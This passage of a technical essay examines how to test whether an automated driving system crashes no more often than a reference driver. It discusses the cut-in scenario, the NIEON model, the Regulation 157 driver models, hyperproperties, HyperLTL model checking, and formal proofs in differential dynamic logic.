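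Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, made the same comparison on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. In 16 of the simulated cases, the ADS was the driver who had to respond and needed an urgent manoeuvre. It avoided 12 collisions and NIEON avoided 10. NIEON also crashed in all four cases where the ADS did, and the ADS's injury risk was lower in each of NIEON's six crashes, so the ADS satisfied pointwise dominance here on both collisions and severity. Sixteen cases from one city are weak evidence about the rest of the scenario space, and Waymo supplied both the ADS and the reference driver.

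Severity scales also involve choices, such as where to set a threshold. Kusano and colleagues count a "serious injury event" when the modelled probability of a serious injury reaches 5 per cent in a crash between vehicles, 1.5 per cent for a child pedestrian, and 10 per cent for other pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. With the 5 per cent threshold, cutting the risk in a crash between cars from 9 per cent to 6 per cent doesn't change the count, while cutting it from 6 per cent to 4 per cent removes an event.

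Near misses pose a similar problem at the other end of the scale. An ADS that stops ten centimetres short and a reference driver who stops two metres short both score 0. Requiring the ADS to leave at least as much room in every scenario would be excessive, because the ADS would fail for leaving 2.8 metres where the reference driver leaves three. A finely divided scenario space solves part of the problem. If the ADS stops ten centimetres short when the cut-in gap is 21 metres, it will usually collide when the gap is 20.8 metres, which is also in the scenario space. A grid with two-metre steps can miss that collision.

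### Conflicts that a driver avoids earlier

A careful driver avoids many crashes long before hard braking is needed. Of the 36 avoidable crashes in which Scanlon and colleagues put the ADS in the responding role, the ADS prevented 20 by ordinary driving, such as keeping to the speed limit or slowing early. The comparison with NIEON covered only the other 16. In those, NIEON took over at the speed and position the ADS had already chosen, so it benefited from the ADS's caution.

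The reference driver would also inherit any recklessness from the ADS. If an ADS approaches too fast, the reference driver starts from the same speed and may crash too, which makes the crash look unpreventable. In one of the Chandler cases, NIEON did slightly worse than the person in the original fatal crash. That person had been driving just below the speed limit, whereas NIEON started at the limit, as the ADS did.

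Whether the ADS did at least as well as the reference driver in the Santa Monica crash depends on how fast the reference driver would have approached. The American road safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), noted that the crash happened near a primary school at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. *Better Than Whom?* (Changing Lanes, 2026) reports the safety researcher Philip Koopman's argument that a careful driver would have slowed before any child appeared. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that approached at just under 16 mph would have stopped before contact, because 17² − 6² is about 15.9². By the same calculation, the modelled human would have stopped from just under 10 mph, and probably from slightly more, since a slower car also covers less ground during the driver's reaction. If the modelled human started at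 17 mph, as Scanlon's method implies, the ADS did better than the reference driver, but it did worse than a reference driver who approaches a school at 10 mph would have done.

An authority can fix this by starting the scenario earlier and letting each driver choose a speed. This requires a reference driver that can drive normally as well as react, and Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge that NIEON cannot drive normally. Changing Lanes also discusses the risk of hindsight, since almost any crash looks preventable if the reference driver is allowed to have been going slower. The approach speed therefore has to follow from what was visible beforehand, and somebody has to write it into the model before the crash.

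### Reference drivers with random reaction times

In the last section's cut-in, with a closing speed of 10 m/s, the driver in model 1 starts braking after 1.15 seconds and so needs a gap of 21 metres to avoid a collision. At a gap of 20 metres, a driver who reacted in less than about 1.05 seconds would avoid it. Suppose reaction times vary and 30 per cent of drivers would react that fast. Is this cut-in preventable?

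One answer is that the ADS's probability of crashing in this scenario must be no higher than the reference driver's, here 70 per cent. This is very strict for an ADS that behaves identically on every run, because its probability of crashing is either 0 or 1. It therefore has to avoid every crash that the reference driver has any chance of avoiding.

Comparing each run of the ADS with one run of the reference driver can be stricter still. If both have random delays, drawn independently, even an exact copy of the reference driver fails. Both crash in 70 per cent of runs, so in 21 per cent of pairs (0.7 × 0.3) the copy crashes and the reference driver does not. The method makes sense only if both drivers receive the same random draws wherever they share a source of randomness.

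The most practical answer is to fix the reaction time at a chosen percentile. At 20 metres, a median driver would crash and a driver among the quickest fifth would not, so whoever picks the percentile openly decides the outcome, and each scenario again has a yes-or-no result. Kusano and colleagues do something close to this by shifting NIEON's response times up or down. They require a quicker response in conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than in conflicts with vehicles, because collisions with people outside a car are more likely to be severe.

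### Harm to somebody else

An ADS can avoid the car that cuts in by swerving into a cyclist, or by braking so hard that the car behind runs into it. If a(s) records only contact with the car that cut in, both outcomes count as successes. Kusano and colleagues leave later crashes with other road users out of their test because including them would require predicting how those people behave. They also don't count impacts that affect only the rear of the ADS vehicle, because they assume the ADS and NIEON would fare the same in them. That assumption is reasonable for a car waiting in a queue, but less clearly so when the ADS brakes earlier or harder than a human would, because the driver behind then faces a different situation.

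Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, imagine a robotaxi fleet that other drivers hit from behind twice as often as they hit human-driven cars. The fleet has made the roads worse even though the driver behind is blamed every time, so Koopman and Widen want safety figures to include every crash, whoever was at fault. Emergency braking systems provide a precedent. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) interprets an example in the standard ISO 21448 to mean that such a system must not cause more rear-end collisions than it could prevent.

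Adding up everyone's harm in a scenario closes the loophole but allows less harm to a passenger to offset more harm to a cyclist. To rule that out, an authority has to compare harm person by person, or at least separately for people inside and outside the vehicle.

### Systems that cannot be ranked

Pointwise dominance is a partial order on drivers. One driver is at least as good as another if the second also crashes in every scenario in which the first crashes. If an ADS dominates model 1 and model 1 dominates some weaker driver, the ADS dominates the weaker driver too. But many pairs of drivers cannot be ranked this way. In the table of 10,000 cut-ins, neither the ADS nor the reference driver dominates the other, so an ADS that fails pointwise dominance is not necessarily worse than the reference driver.

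Software updates often remove some crashes and introduce others. An update that removes fifteen crashes and introduces five is neither better nor worse than the old version in this sense, because each version crashes in scenarios where the other doesn't. An authority can still test each version against the reference driver. The new version passes if the reference driver also crashes in every scenario where the new version does, including those five.

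A different problem with the tolerance rule is that tolerances add up. If each version is allowed to crash in 0.1 per cent of the scenarios that its predecessor survived, the tenth update could crash in 1 per cent of the scenarios that the original survived. Each release therefore needs to be compared with the reference driver as well as with the previous release.

Requiring an ADS to match two reference drivers is stricter than requiring it to match either alone. Suppose model 1 crashes in 200 scenarios, the Fuzzy Safety Model in 150, and both of them in 120. The ADS may then crash only in those 120, because it must avoid every crash that either model avoids. This is equivalent to matching a driver who uses the better of two driving styles in every scenario, and such a driver may not exist. NIEON is already a composite of this kind, since it keeps the best of three manoeuvres.

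Human drivers can also avoid crashes that a model does not. Olleja and colleagues took 38 cut-ins in which American drivers had narrowly avoided a crash and replaced the drivers' braking with the responses of the Regulation 157 models. Model 1 crashed in three of them. An ADS could match model 1 in all 38 and still have three crashes that the human drivers avoided.

### Every situation, or fewer crashes overall?

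The argument for comparing averages is that the ADS has 20 fewer crashes per 10,000 cut-ins than the reference driver, and an authority that rejects it because of the ten counterexamples loses that benefit. The real loss is larger, because the people who would drive instead are ordinary drivers, some of them tired or drunk. If they crash in 150 of the 10,000 cut-ins, rejecting the ADS leads to 80 more crashes.

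This reasoning underlies positive risk balance, the principle that automated vehicles should cause less harm overall than human drivers. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving made this a condition of licensing in 2017, requiring "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". German implementing rules call for test cases that can show an increase in safety over human-driven vehicles, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025). Engineers estimate the risk by multiplying each scenario's frequency by the probability of a crash and its severity, then adding up the results, according to *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025). Kalra and Groves, cited by Scanlon and colleagues, calculated that society gains more from deploying a marginally better system soon than from waiting for a much better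 one.

Koopman and Widen accept that positive risk balance is necessary but deny that it is sufficient. One of their objections is about measurement. In their example, a fleet looks 10 per cent safer than human drivers only because it has automatic emergency brakes that older cars lack, and switching on the computer driver makes the same car more dangerous. A reference driver avoids this confusion if it drives the same vehicle as the ADS, so Scanlon and colleagues gave both drivers the same model of van.

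Koopman and Widen's other objection is that courts do not let a good driving record excuse running a red light. They write that "someone who saves 1000 lives does not get a coupon for one free homicide". This is a strong argument for judging each crash by what a careful driver would have done, but it supports pointwise dominance more as a test of blame than as a condition of approval. Koopman and Widen ask manufacturers to minimise negligent crashes, a weaker requirement than having none anywhere in the scenario space.

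An ADS can fail the strict definition and still leave nobody worse off. If everybody met the same mix of scenarios, an ADS with fewer crashes on average would lower everybody's risk, even with ten counterexamples. The strict definition protects people when the counterexamples fall on some more than others, as with the motorcyclists. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that the public would accept a vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants and 100 more pedestrians. In a 2020 report, European Commission experts likewise held that no category of road user should face a higher risk. The group rule meets that concern without requiring perfection, provided that the groups separate people whose risks differ. A manufacturer could hide a higher risk to motorcyclists by grouping motorcycles with cars.

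So the group rule looks like the better condition for approval, but searching for counterexamples is still worthwhile. Every car in the fleet runs the same software, so a counterexample is a fault that will recur wherever the scenario does, and engineers can often repair it. An authority could require the manufacturer to explain or fix each counterexample it finds, without making approval wait until none exist.

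British law has adopted parts of both positions. According to the government's consultation *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make roads safer overall than they would be without automated vehicles. The government proposes to set the standard at "equivalent to" the careful and competent driver, because it expects a higher one to delay deployment and its benefits. The Act does not specify whether a vehicle has to be as safe as that driver in each situation or only on average.

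## Why can one recorded drive not settle the comparison?

Whichever way a court reads the Act, an inspector needs more than a recording of what the automated vehicle did. In the earlier cut-in, the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and another car merges at 24 km/h. If the gap is 22 metres when the other car leaves its wandering zone, and the ADS starts braking 1.5 seconds later at 6 m/s², the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of 14 km/h. The driver in model 1 would have avoided this crash with a metre to spare, but the driver in the Joint Research Centre's version of model 1 would have crashed too. On the same recording, the ADS therefore fails against one reference driver and passes against the other.

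### Properties of one run and of many

Security researchers met the same problem earlier. A program that prints 7 has leaked a secret only if a different secret would have changed the output, and nobody can tell that from a log of one run. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives a general theory of requirements that can only be checked by comparing runs.

A trace property is a set of acceptable traces. A system satisfies it if every trace the system can produce belongs to the set, so an inspector can judge each trace without looking at any other. A hyperproperty is a set of acceptable systems, where each system is represented by the set of all traces it can produce.

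Their example is the response time of a service. "The mean response time in each run is below one second" is a trace property, and "the mean response time over all runs is below one second" is a hyperproperty. Suppose each day is one run with the same number of requests, and the service averages 0.5 seconds on nine days and 3 seconds on the tenth. The tenth day violates the trace property, but the hyperproperty holds because the mean over all ten days is 0.75 seconds. The tenth day's log alone is not enough to calculate that mean.

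A minimum following distance is a trace property, which means we can check each run against it separately. Pointwise dominance relates a run of the ADS to a run of the reference driver, so one recorded drive is not enough to check it. If we treat the two drivers as one system that begins by choosing who drives, pointwise dominance is a hyperproperty of that system, which means it is a property of the set of runs and not of each run separately.

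### What proves a violation

A finite recording can prove that some trace properties have been violated. Clarkson and Schneider call these safety properties. Each violation involves a "bad thing" that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo. "The ego vehicle never collides" is a safety property. A recording up to the moment of contact is a bad prefix, because every possible continuation of it also violates the property. "The ego vehicle eventually restores its following distance" has no bad prefix, because the vehicle could still restore the distance after any finite recording ends.

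For a safety hyperproperty, the bad thing that proves a violation is a finite set of finite recordings. If two recordings are always enough, the requirement is a 2-safety hyperproperty. For example, a program may be required to give the same answer whenever it receives the same question. No single run can break this rule, but two runs that give different answers to the same question do, and no further run can undo the violation.

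Rules about averages are different, because later results can always offset a bad record. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of mean response time, which enough quick responses will always bring down. A crash rate over all drives can recover in the same way, so a fleet's log can make a breach very probable but never certain. Pointwise dominance seems easier to refute. One ADS run with a collision and one matching reference run without a collision may be enough, depending on what "matching" means and how long the runs last.

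### Writing the requirement as a formula

HyperLTL, which Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties*, is a language for requirements on several traces. It extends linear temporal logic (LTL), whose formulas describe how true-or-false facts change along one trace. In LTL, G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". HyperLTL adds "for every trace" (∀) and "there is a trace" (∃), and labels each fact with the trace it belongs to. The rule about questions and answers becomes

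∀π ∀π′. G(in_π = in_π′) → G(out_π = out_π′),

which Fortin, Kuijer and colleagues (2023) use as an example in *HyperLTL Satisfiability Is Highly Undecidable, HyperCTL* is Even Harder*. For any two runs, if the inputs always agree, the outputs always agree.

For the driving requirement, let α be a run of the ADS and ρ a run of the reference driver. "Start" means the road and the starting positions and speeds, and "crash" means that the ego vehicle is in a collision. Until now, a scenario has also fixed how other road users behave. Suppose the model leaves this open, so the car that cuts in may hold its speed or brake to a stop. Several reference runs then have the same start as a given ADS run, so the requirement can be read in two ways.

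In the strong reading, no ADS collision may have a matching reference run without a collision:

∀α ∀ρ. (start_α = start_ρ ∧ F crash_α) → F crash_ρ.

In the weak reading, every ADS collision must have at least one matching reference run with a collision:

∀α ∃ρ. F crash_α → (start_α = start_ρ ∧ F crash_ρ).

With a gap of 22 metres, model 1 avoids the merging car if that car holds its speed, but hits it if that car brakes at 7 m/s² while merging. The table compares an exact copy of model 1 with the ADS from the recorded crash.

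| | Other car holds its speed | Other car brakes to a stop | Strong reading | Weak reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 as reference driver | No crash | Crash | | |
| ADS that copies model 1 | No crash | Crash | Fails | Passes |
| ADS from the recorded crash | Crash | Crash | Fails | Passes |

Neither reading gives sensible results here. Under the strong reading, even the copy fails, because its run with a braking car is compared to the reference driver's run with a steady one. Under the weak reading, an ADS that hits a steady car passes, because the reference driver would have hit a braking one.

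The solution is to require the other car to behave the same way in both runs, by adding the condition G(other_α = other_ρ). If the reference driver is deterministic, exactly one reference run then matches each ADS run, and the two readings agree. The copy passes and the other ADS fails, as they should. The original readings are still useful as bounds, because an ADS that passes the strong reading also passes this matched comparison, and one that fails the weak reading also fails it.

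The strong reading is easier to check, because one pair of runs is enough to refute it. To refute the weak reading, an inspector needs an ADS collision and a demonstration that no matching reference run has a collision, which means checking every matching reference run. The weak reading is not 2-safety, or k-safety for any number k of recordings. Clarkson and Schneider prove that a system satisfying a k-safety requirement still satisfies it after some of its traces are removed. But if we remove the reference driver's crash into the braking car, the copy's crash no longer has a matching reference crash, so the copy fails the weak reading.

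### Why the scenario needs a time limit

Even the strong reading, as written above, is not 2-safety. A violation consists of an ADS run with a collision and a matching reference run that never has one. A finite recording can show the collision, but it cannot show that the reference driver never collides, because a driver who has gone ten seconds without a crash may crash in the eleventh. Any finite pair of recordings might therefore satisfy the requirement once the reference run continues.

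Engineers can restore 2-safety by giving every scenario a fixed length, such as ten seconds, and replacing "at some moment" with "within ten seconds". A reference driver who reaches the end without a collision then counts as having avoided one, so two ten-second recordings are enough to prove a violation.

The limit must not be too short. Suppose the gap is 20 metres and the ADS never brakes, so the ego vehicle hits the other car after 2.0 seconds. Model 1 also crashes, but only after about 2.3 seconds. With a limit of 2.1 seconds, model 1 would appear to have avoided the crash, and the ADS would wrongly fail. In this cut-in, model 1 has either crashed or matched the other car's speed within 2.8 seconds, so any limit of three seconds or more gives the same verdict, provided that the other car holds its speed.

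A recorder that stops at the moment of impact causes the same error. Finkbeiner's *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (2025) describes a version of HyperLTL for finite recordings in which the comparison ends when the shortest recording does. If the ADS recording ends at 2.0 seconds, the comparison leaves out the reference driver's later crash. Clarkson and Schneider's convention avoids this by repeating the final state of a run that has ended, so a crashed vehicle stays crashed until the time limit.

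### Running both drives as one system

If the reference driver is a deterministic program, as in Annex 3, an engineer can combine the two drives into a single product system. Its state at each moment consists of the other car's position and speed, the ego vehicle's position and speed under the ADS, and its position and speed under the reference driver. For the 22-metre cut-in, one run of the product looks like this:

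| Seconds since the other car left its wandering zone | Gap under the ADS | Gap under model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0 m | 22.0 m |
| 1.5 | 7.0 m | 7.1 m |
| 2.0 | 2.8 m | 3.3 m |
| 2.5 | 0 (collision) | 1.3 m |
| 2.8 | Collided | 1.0 m |

The comparison is now an ordinary safety property of the product, namely that no run reaches the time limit with a collision under the ADS and none under the reference driver. Clarkson and Schneider prove more generally that any k-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of k copies running side by side. Security researchers call the construction self-composition because the copies are usually of the same program.

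Ordinary proof methods then apply, such as looking for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. If the gap under the ADS never became smaller than the gap under model 1, the ADS could not have a collision that model 1 avoids. In the table, that condition fails at 1.5 seconds.

If an engineer works out the reference driver's critical gaps in advance, as in the Annex 3 charts, the comparison becomes a rule for one drive. "If the gap exceeds the critical value, the ADS must not collide" is a trace property, which an inspector can check on one recording. The rule still depends on a second drive, which was simulated to produce the chart, and a different reference driver would need a new chart.

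Even if the inspector has the reference program, a crash log may lack part of the scenario. The ADS hit the other car after 2.5 seconds, but model 1 would not have matched the other car's speed until 2.8 seconds. The log does not show what the other car would have done in those last 0.3 seconds without the crash, so the inspector has to assume that it would have kept its speed.

### What the product costs and when it fails

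The main difficulty is the number of states to check. If a coarse model allows 200 positions and 50 speeds for the ego vehicle, one driver has 10,000 states and a pair of drivers has up to 100 million, not counting the other car's states. Many combinations never occur, since both drives begin in the same place. *OmegaHyper* (Pacheco, 2026) reports a worked example from computer security in which only 979 of 7,320 combinations were reachable. But real driving software, with its neural networks, is far too large to enumerate, so an exhaustive check has to use a simplified model of the ADS. Engineers can also run the real software beside the reference driver in simulation, but each run settles only one scenario.

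The reduction fails for a random driver because such a driver has several possible runs in the same scenario. HyperLTL can express which runs are possible, but not how probable they are. Under the strong reading, even a copy of the random driver fails, as in the earlier comparison of independent runs. Under the weak reading, an ADS could crash every time and still pass, even if the reference driver crashed only once in a million runs. A useful requirement has to compare probabilities, and researchers have developed other logics for this, such as HyperPCTL*. *Bayesian Statistical Model Checking for Multi-agent Systems using HyperPCTL\** (Das and Prabhakar, 2022) gives a method for checking such requirements by sampling.

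Road users who react to the ego vehicle cause a different problem. Suppose the driver who is cutting in turns back if the ego vehicle fails to slow down. The other car then moves differently in the two runs, so no reference run meets the condition that it behave identically throughout. The ADS passes by default under the strong reading, because there is no matching run to compare its crash with, but fails by default under the weak reading, because no reference crash can excuse it.

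An engineer can avoid this problem by fixing the rule for how the other driver reacts, instead of fixing the other car's movements. The product then needs two copies of the other car, and the verdict depends on whether the rule resembles how a real driver reacts.

### What a computer can decide

A computer can always decide whether a HyperLTL formula holds for a finite model. It does this by model checking, which tests the formula against every run of the model. The amount of computation needed depends mostly on how often the formula switches between "for every" and "there is".

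The strong reading has no switch, and checking it amounts to searching the product for one bad state. According to Finkbeiner, the memory required grows only with the logarithm of the model's size. The weak reading has one switch. To show that an ADS crash has no matching reference crash, the checker must track every state the reference driver could be in at each moment. A model with 20 states has more than a million possible sets of states. In theory, memory that grows polynomially with the model's size is enough for one switch, but running time can grow exponentially. Each further switch adds another exponential to both memory and running time.

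A time limit also helps. If the state includes a clock that stops at ten seconds, the model can never return to an earlier state. Finkbeiner reports much lower theoretical complexity for such loop-free models, although a clock with 100 steps makes the model up to 100 times larger.

Clarkson and colleagues' 2014 prototype handled models of up to ten states in about ten seconds but did not scale to 1,000 states. Pacheco's tool, OmegaHyper, solved 22 of 120 published test problems that neither of its two predecessors could, each within 1,000 seconds on a laptop. Its running example is a program with three threads and a three-bit secret, which takes 9,342 states if the checker lists them all. These models are tiny compared with traffic, where position and speed vary continuously. *Relational Differential Dynamic Logic* (Kolčák, Dubut and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses proofs that compare two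 moving vehicles directly.

Other tools search only up to a fixed number of steps. Pacheco explains that these often find violations faster but cannot in general prove that a requirement holds. If the system halts before the step limit, as driving scenarios with a time limit do, some of these tools can also prove that the requirement holds.

An engineer can also supply the matching reference crashes instead of searching for them. MCHyper, an early checker, handles "there is" only if the user provides an explicit witness, according to *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025). For the weak reading, the obvious witness is the reference driver's run against the same behaviour of the other car. If that run ends in a collision whenever the ADS run does, the weak reading holds. If it sometimes does not, the weak reading may still hold through some other run, but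 the ADS has failed the matched comparison, which is the better test.

Satisfiability, or whether any system at all could satisfy a formula, is harder to decide. Someone drafting rules may need to decide it to know whether two requirements contradict each other. *Deciding Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner and Hahn, 2016) shows that a computer can decide satisfiability for formulas that use only "for every", like the strong reading, and can also decide whether one such formula implies another. For formulas of the form "for every, there is", like the weak reading, the paper proves that no algorithm can decide satisfiability in all cases.

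Fortin and colleagues go further and prove that no procedure can reliably confirm every satisfiable HyperLTL formula, even if it may run forever on the unsatisfiable ones. These results concern arbitrary formulas, so a particular pair of driving rules may still be easy to reconcile by hand. They also don't affect model checking, so a computer can still decide whether a given finite model of an ADS satisfies the weak reading.

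## What can be proved about a vehicle and a reference driver?

In the simplest version of the cut-in, a pen-and-paper proof can show that the gap under the ADS never becomes smaller than the gap under the reference driver. The ego vehicle again travels at 60 km/h, another car merges at 24 km/h, and no vehicle is behind. The other car moves the same way in both runs.

### A proof by comparing speeds

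Time t starts when the other car leaves its wandering zone, and G is the gap at that moment. The other car has covered a distance y(t) since then. The ego vehicle has covered x_A(t) under the ADS and x_R(t) under the reference driver, at speeds v_A and v_R. The two gaps are

gap_A = G + y(t) − x_A(t) and gap_R = G + y(t) − x_R(t).

Subtracting one from the other gives

gap_A − gap_R = x_R(t) − x_A(t) = ∫₀ᵗ (v_R − v_A) ds.

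If the ADS is never faster than the reference driver, the integral is never negative, so the ADS always has at least as large a gap. If the reference driver stays behind the other car without touching it, so does the ADS.

The starting gap G and the other car's motion y(t) cancel out, so the proof holds whatever their values, even if the other car brakes to a stop, provided that the ADS is slower than the reference driver in each case.

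To use the proof, an engineer must turn "never faster" into properties of the ADS. Suppose each driver waits for a delay d, increases braking evenly over τ seconds to a maximum b, then brakes at b until the ego vehicle matches the other car's steady speed. Model 1 has d = 1.15 s, τ = 0.6 s and b = 7.59 m/s². The ADS is never faster than model 1 if its delay is no longer, its braking builds up at least as quickly and its maximum braking is at least as high. An ADS with a delay of 0.5 seconds that reaches 9 m/s² in 0.2 seconds meets all three conditions. Model 1's two-second threshold doesn't affect this result, because it can only make model 1 brake later.

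These conditions are sufficient but stricter than necessary. With closing speed v, a driver of this kind uses up a gap of

D = v (d + τ/2) + v² / (2b) − bτ² / 24

before matching the other car's speed. For model 1 at 10 m/s this gives the familiar 21.0 metres. As long as the other car holds its speed, the ADS only needs a D no larger than the reference driver's. An ADS that brakes at no more than 6 m/s², with the same build-up rate as model 1, still qualifies at a closing speed of 10 m/s if it starts within 1.03 seconds. At 20 m/s it has to start within 0.86 seconds.

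### Where the proof breaks

An ADS that brakes later but harder is faster than the reference driver at first and slower afterwards, so the speed curves cross and the proof does not apply. Suppose it waits 1.5 seconds and then reaches 9 m/s² in 0.2 seconds. Its speed drops below model 1's only after about 2.4 seconds. Whether that is soon enough depends on the closing speed:

| Closing speed | Gap needed by model 1 | Gap needed by the ADS |
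|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 21.0 m | 21.5 m |
| 15 m/s | 36.5 m | 36.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 55.2 m | 54.2 m |

At 10 m/s, every starting gap between 21.0 and 21.5 metres is a counterexample. At 20 m/s, the same ADS does better than model 1.

Sometimes it is safer to pass the other car before it reaches the vehicle's path. In the earlier slow cut-in, where the other car drifts across at 0.5 m/s from 18 metres ahead, the Fuzzy Safety Model keeps its speed and passes with two metres to spare. An ADS that brakes gently at 1 m/s² from the start is always slower, but it has gained only 25.5 of the 28 metres it needs to pass when the other car reaches its path, so the other car drives into its side. The proof therefore requires the reference driver to stay behind.

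Swerving causes a similar problem, because the proof only measures distance along the road. At a gap of 15 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, a reference driver who steers into an empty lane after one second, with a sideways acceleration of 4 m/s², clears the merging car by about 12 centimetres. An ADS that stays in its lane and starts braking after 0.6 seconds, as hard as model 1, needs a gap of 15.5 metres to avoid a collision, so it crashes.

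Braking earlier can cause a crash if a van is ten metres behind the ego vehicle. Suppose the van's driver watches the merging car, starts braking after 1.9 seconds and slows at 7 m/s² to 24 km/h. If model 1 is driving the ego vehicle, the van comes 5.2 metres closer and ends up 4.8 metres behind. If the ADS brakes just as hard but 0.8 seconds earlier, the van would need 13.2 metres, so it hits the ego vehicle. If the van's driver had reacted only to the brake lights, with the same delay each time, the van would have come equally close in both runs. To avoid crashes with both the merging car and the van, the distance by which the ADS falls behind the reference driver must always stay smaller than the gap the reference driver would have had to the van.

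y(t) also fails to cancel if the merging driver reacts to the ego vehicle. Suppose that driver checks the mirror after 0.8 seconds, turns back if the ego vehicle is still at full speed, and otherwise merges and brakes to a stop at 7 m/s². With a starting gap of 16 metres, the reference driver is still at 60 km/h at that moment, so the other car turns back and there is no collision. An ADS that starts braking after 0.2 seconds appears to be giving way, so the other car pulls in and stops. The ADS then needs 26.5 metres to stop but has only 24.5. The proof can be repaired by assuming that a slower ego vehicle never causes the other car to fall further back, but this is an assumption about how people drive.

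### Relational differential dynamic logic

The computer scientist André Platzer developed differential dynamic logic, a formal language for proofs about continuous movement. It describes a vehicle as a hybrid program, which combines ordinary instructions with differential equations. The formula [α]φ means that φ is true after every run of the program α. To prove that a quantity starting at 1 and growing by 2 per second stays above zero, it is enough to show that the quantity starts above zero and that its rate of change is not negative. This method, called the differential invariant rule, does not require solving the equations. The program KeYmaera X checks each step of such proofs.

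An ordinary proof of this kind concerns one system. To compare two, Kolčák and colleagues give each its own variables and run one after the other, a continuous version of the self-composition described earlier. But the invariant rule needs both systems in a single set of equations, so it doesn't apply here. Without that rule, the prover has to solve each system exactly, which fails when the solutions contain exponentials or logarithms, as they do with air drag.

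Combining the equations is easy if the two runs are compared at the same moment, as in the speed proof, but harder if they are compared at the same place. Suppose two cars start from rest one metre from a wall and accelerate at 1 and 2 m/s². The quicker car hits the wall after 1 second at 2 m/s, and the other after 1.41 seconds at 1.41 m/s. Greater acceleration at every moment is not enough to prove that the quicker car must hit harder, because the slower car has an extra 0.41 seconds to gain speed.

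Kolčák and colleagues solve this by stretching time for one of the cars so that both pass each point together. If the first car's speed is v and the second's is w, they multiply the second car's equations by v/w. Its position then changes at w × v/w = v, the same rate as the first car's, and its speed changes at its acceleration times v/w. The prover can now treat the two cars as one system and look for an invariant. For constant accelerations a and c and starting speeds v₀ and w₀, the invariant is

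a (w² − w₀²) = c (v² − v₀²).

Kolčák and colleagues found it by a computer search and write that they have no intuitive explanation for it. It comes from writing the school physics formula v² = v₀² + 2ax for each car and eliminating the distance x.

They added the method to KeYmaera X and proved three comparisons:

- Of two cars with constant acceleration, the one that accelerates harder and starts at least as fast is at least as fast at any given place.
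- An object slowed by drag proportional to the square of its speed stays at least as fast, at any given place, as one slowed by drag proportional to its speed, if it starts at least as fast and neither starts above 1 unit of speed.
- A car that accelerates hard up to a certain speed and more gently afterwards is never faster, at any given place, than a simplified car that keeps accelerating hard.

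The proofs hold for all distances and for whole ranges of starting speeds, whereas a simulation covers one case at a time. But the systems are small, with two moving objects, at most one switch, and no reaction delay, merging car or brake. Stretching requires both speeds to stay above zero, so the cars cannot be compared by position once one of them has stopped.

The method would be most useful for crashes that neither driver avoids, where the question is which driver hits the other car harder. The motivating claim, that braking earlier lowers the collision speed, is about such crashes. Proving that a system never gets safer as some quantity grows can also reduce testing. For example, if a longer delay is never safer, engineers need to test only the longest delay the ADS can have.

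Another extension, differential refinement logic, can express that one program reaches only states that another can also reach. Prebet and Platzer (2024), in *Uniform Substitution for Differential Refinement Logic*, show that a computer can always decide this for a limited class of programs. In *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), they use the logic to carry a safety proof over to a modified system, sometimes by proving only the changed part. An engineer could prove once that every driver who brakes early and hard enough does at least as well as model 1, and then show that each software version brakes that way. The software would have to be written as a program the logic can handle.

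### Undecidable reachability

Whether an ADS ever crashes where the reference driver doesn't is a reachability question, meaning a question of whether the combined system can get into a certain state. The combined system is a hybrid automaton, which switches between modes, such as coasting and braking, each with its own rule for how speeds and positions change. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) proves that no algorithm can answer reachability questions for all such systems. This holds even if the only continuous quantities are clocks and a single stopwatch, which is a clock that can pause. These systems can simulate any computer, so the algorithm would also have to determine whether an arbitrary program ever halts, which no algorithm can do.

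Henzinger and colleagues also describe a large class of systems for which an algorithm exists. Each quantity in such a system changes at a rate within fixed limits and is reset whenever those limits change, and the system never compares two quantities that have different limits. Cars fall outside this class because a car's speed does not reset when the driver brakes, and measuring the gap between two cars means comparing the positions of cars moving at different speeds.

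This limit applies to general methods and doesn't prevent proofs about particular systems. If both drivers switch modes a fixed number of times and braking is constant or increases evenly, positions are polynomials in time. Statements about polynomials over the real numbers are decidable, and KeYmaera X relies on this.

Recent work avoids undecidability by excluding statements that are only barely true. *Differential Equations as Fixpoints and Games* (2025) shows that proof search can decide safety and reachability for polynomial differential equations if the statement is robust, which roughly means that points exactly on a boundary don't affect it. *Complete Robust Hybrid Systems Reachability* (Abou El Wafa and Platzer, 2026) covers systems that also switch modes and repeat loops without a time limit, and proves that every true reachability statement in a robust form has a proof. Such a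 proof could confirm that a counterexample exists when comparing two drivers, but the theorem does not guarantee a proof that none exists. For systems that move in discrete time steps, *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems* (2026) reports that reachability is decidable under robustness, and needs only polynomial memory under a stronger version of it.

An ADS that barely matches the reference driver does not satisfy the comparison robustly. A perfect copy of model 1 has no counterexamples, but a copy that reacts a thousandth of a second later has some just above 21 metres. These results therefore help only if the ADS beats the reference driver by some margin. Even then, a search that is guaranteed to end may still take too long for a real car.

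### Learned driving software

The speed proof treats the ADS as a delay and a braking curve, but in many automated vehicles, neural networks interpret the sensor data and choose what to do. A network is a long list of numbers, and nobody can read off a rule such as "brakes within 0.5 seconds" from them. Daggitt, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* that equations for the road and the vehicle split into meaningful parts, such as speed and distance, whereas a network's internal values do not.

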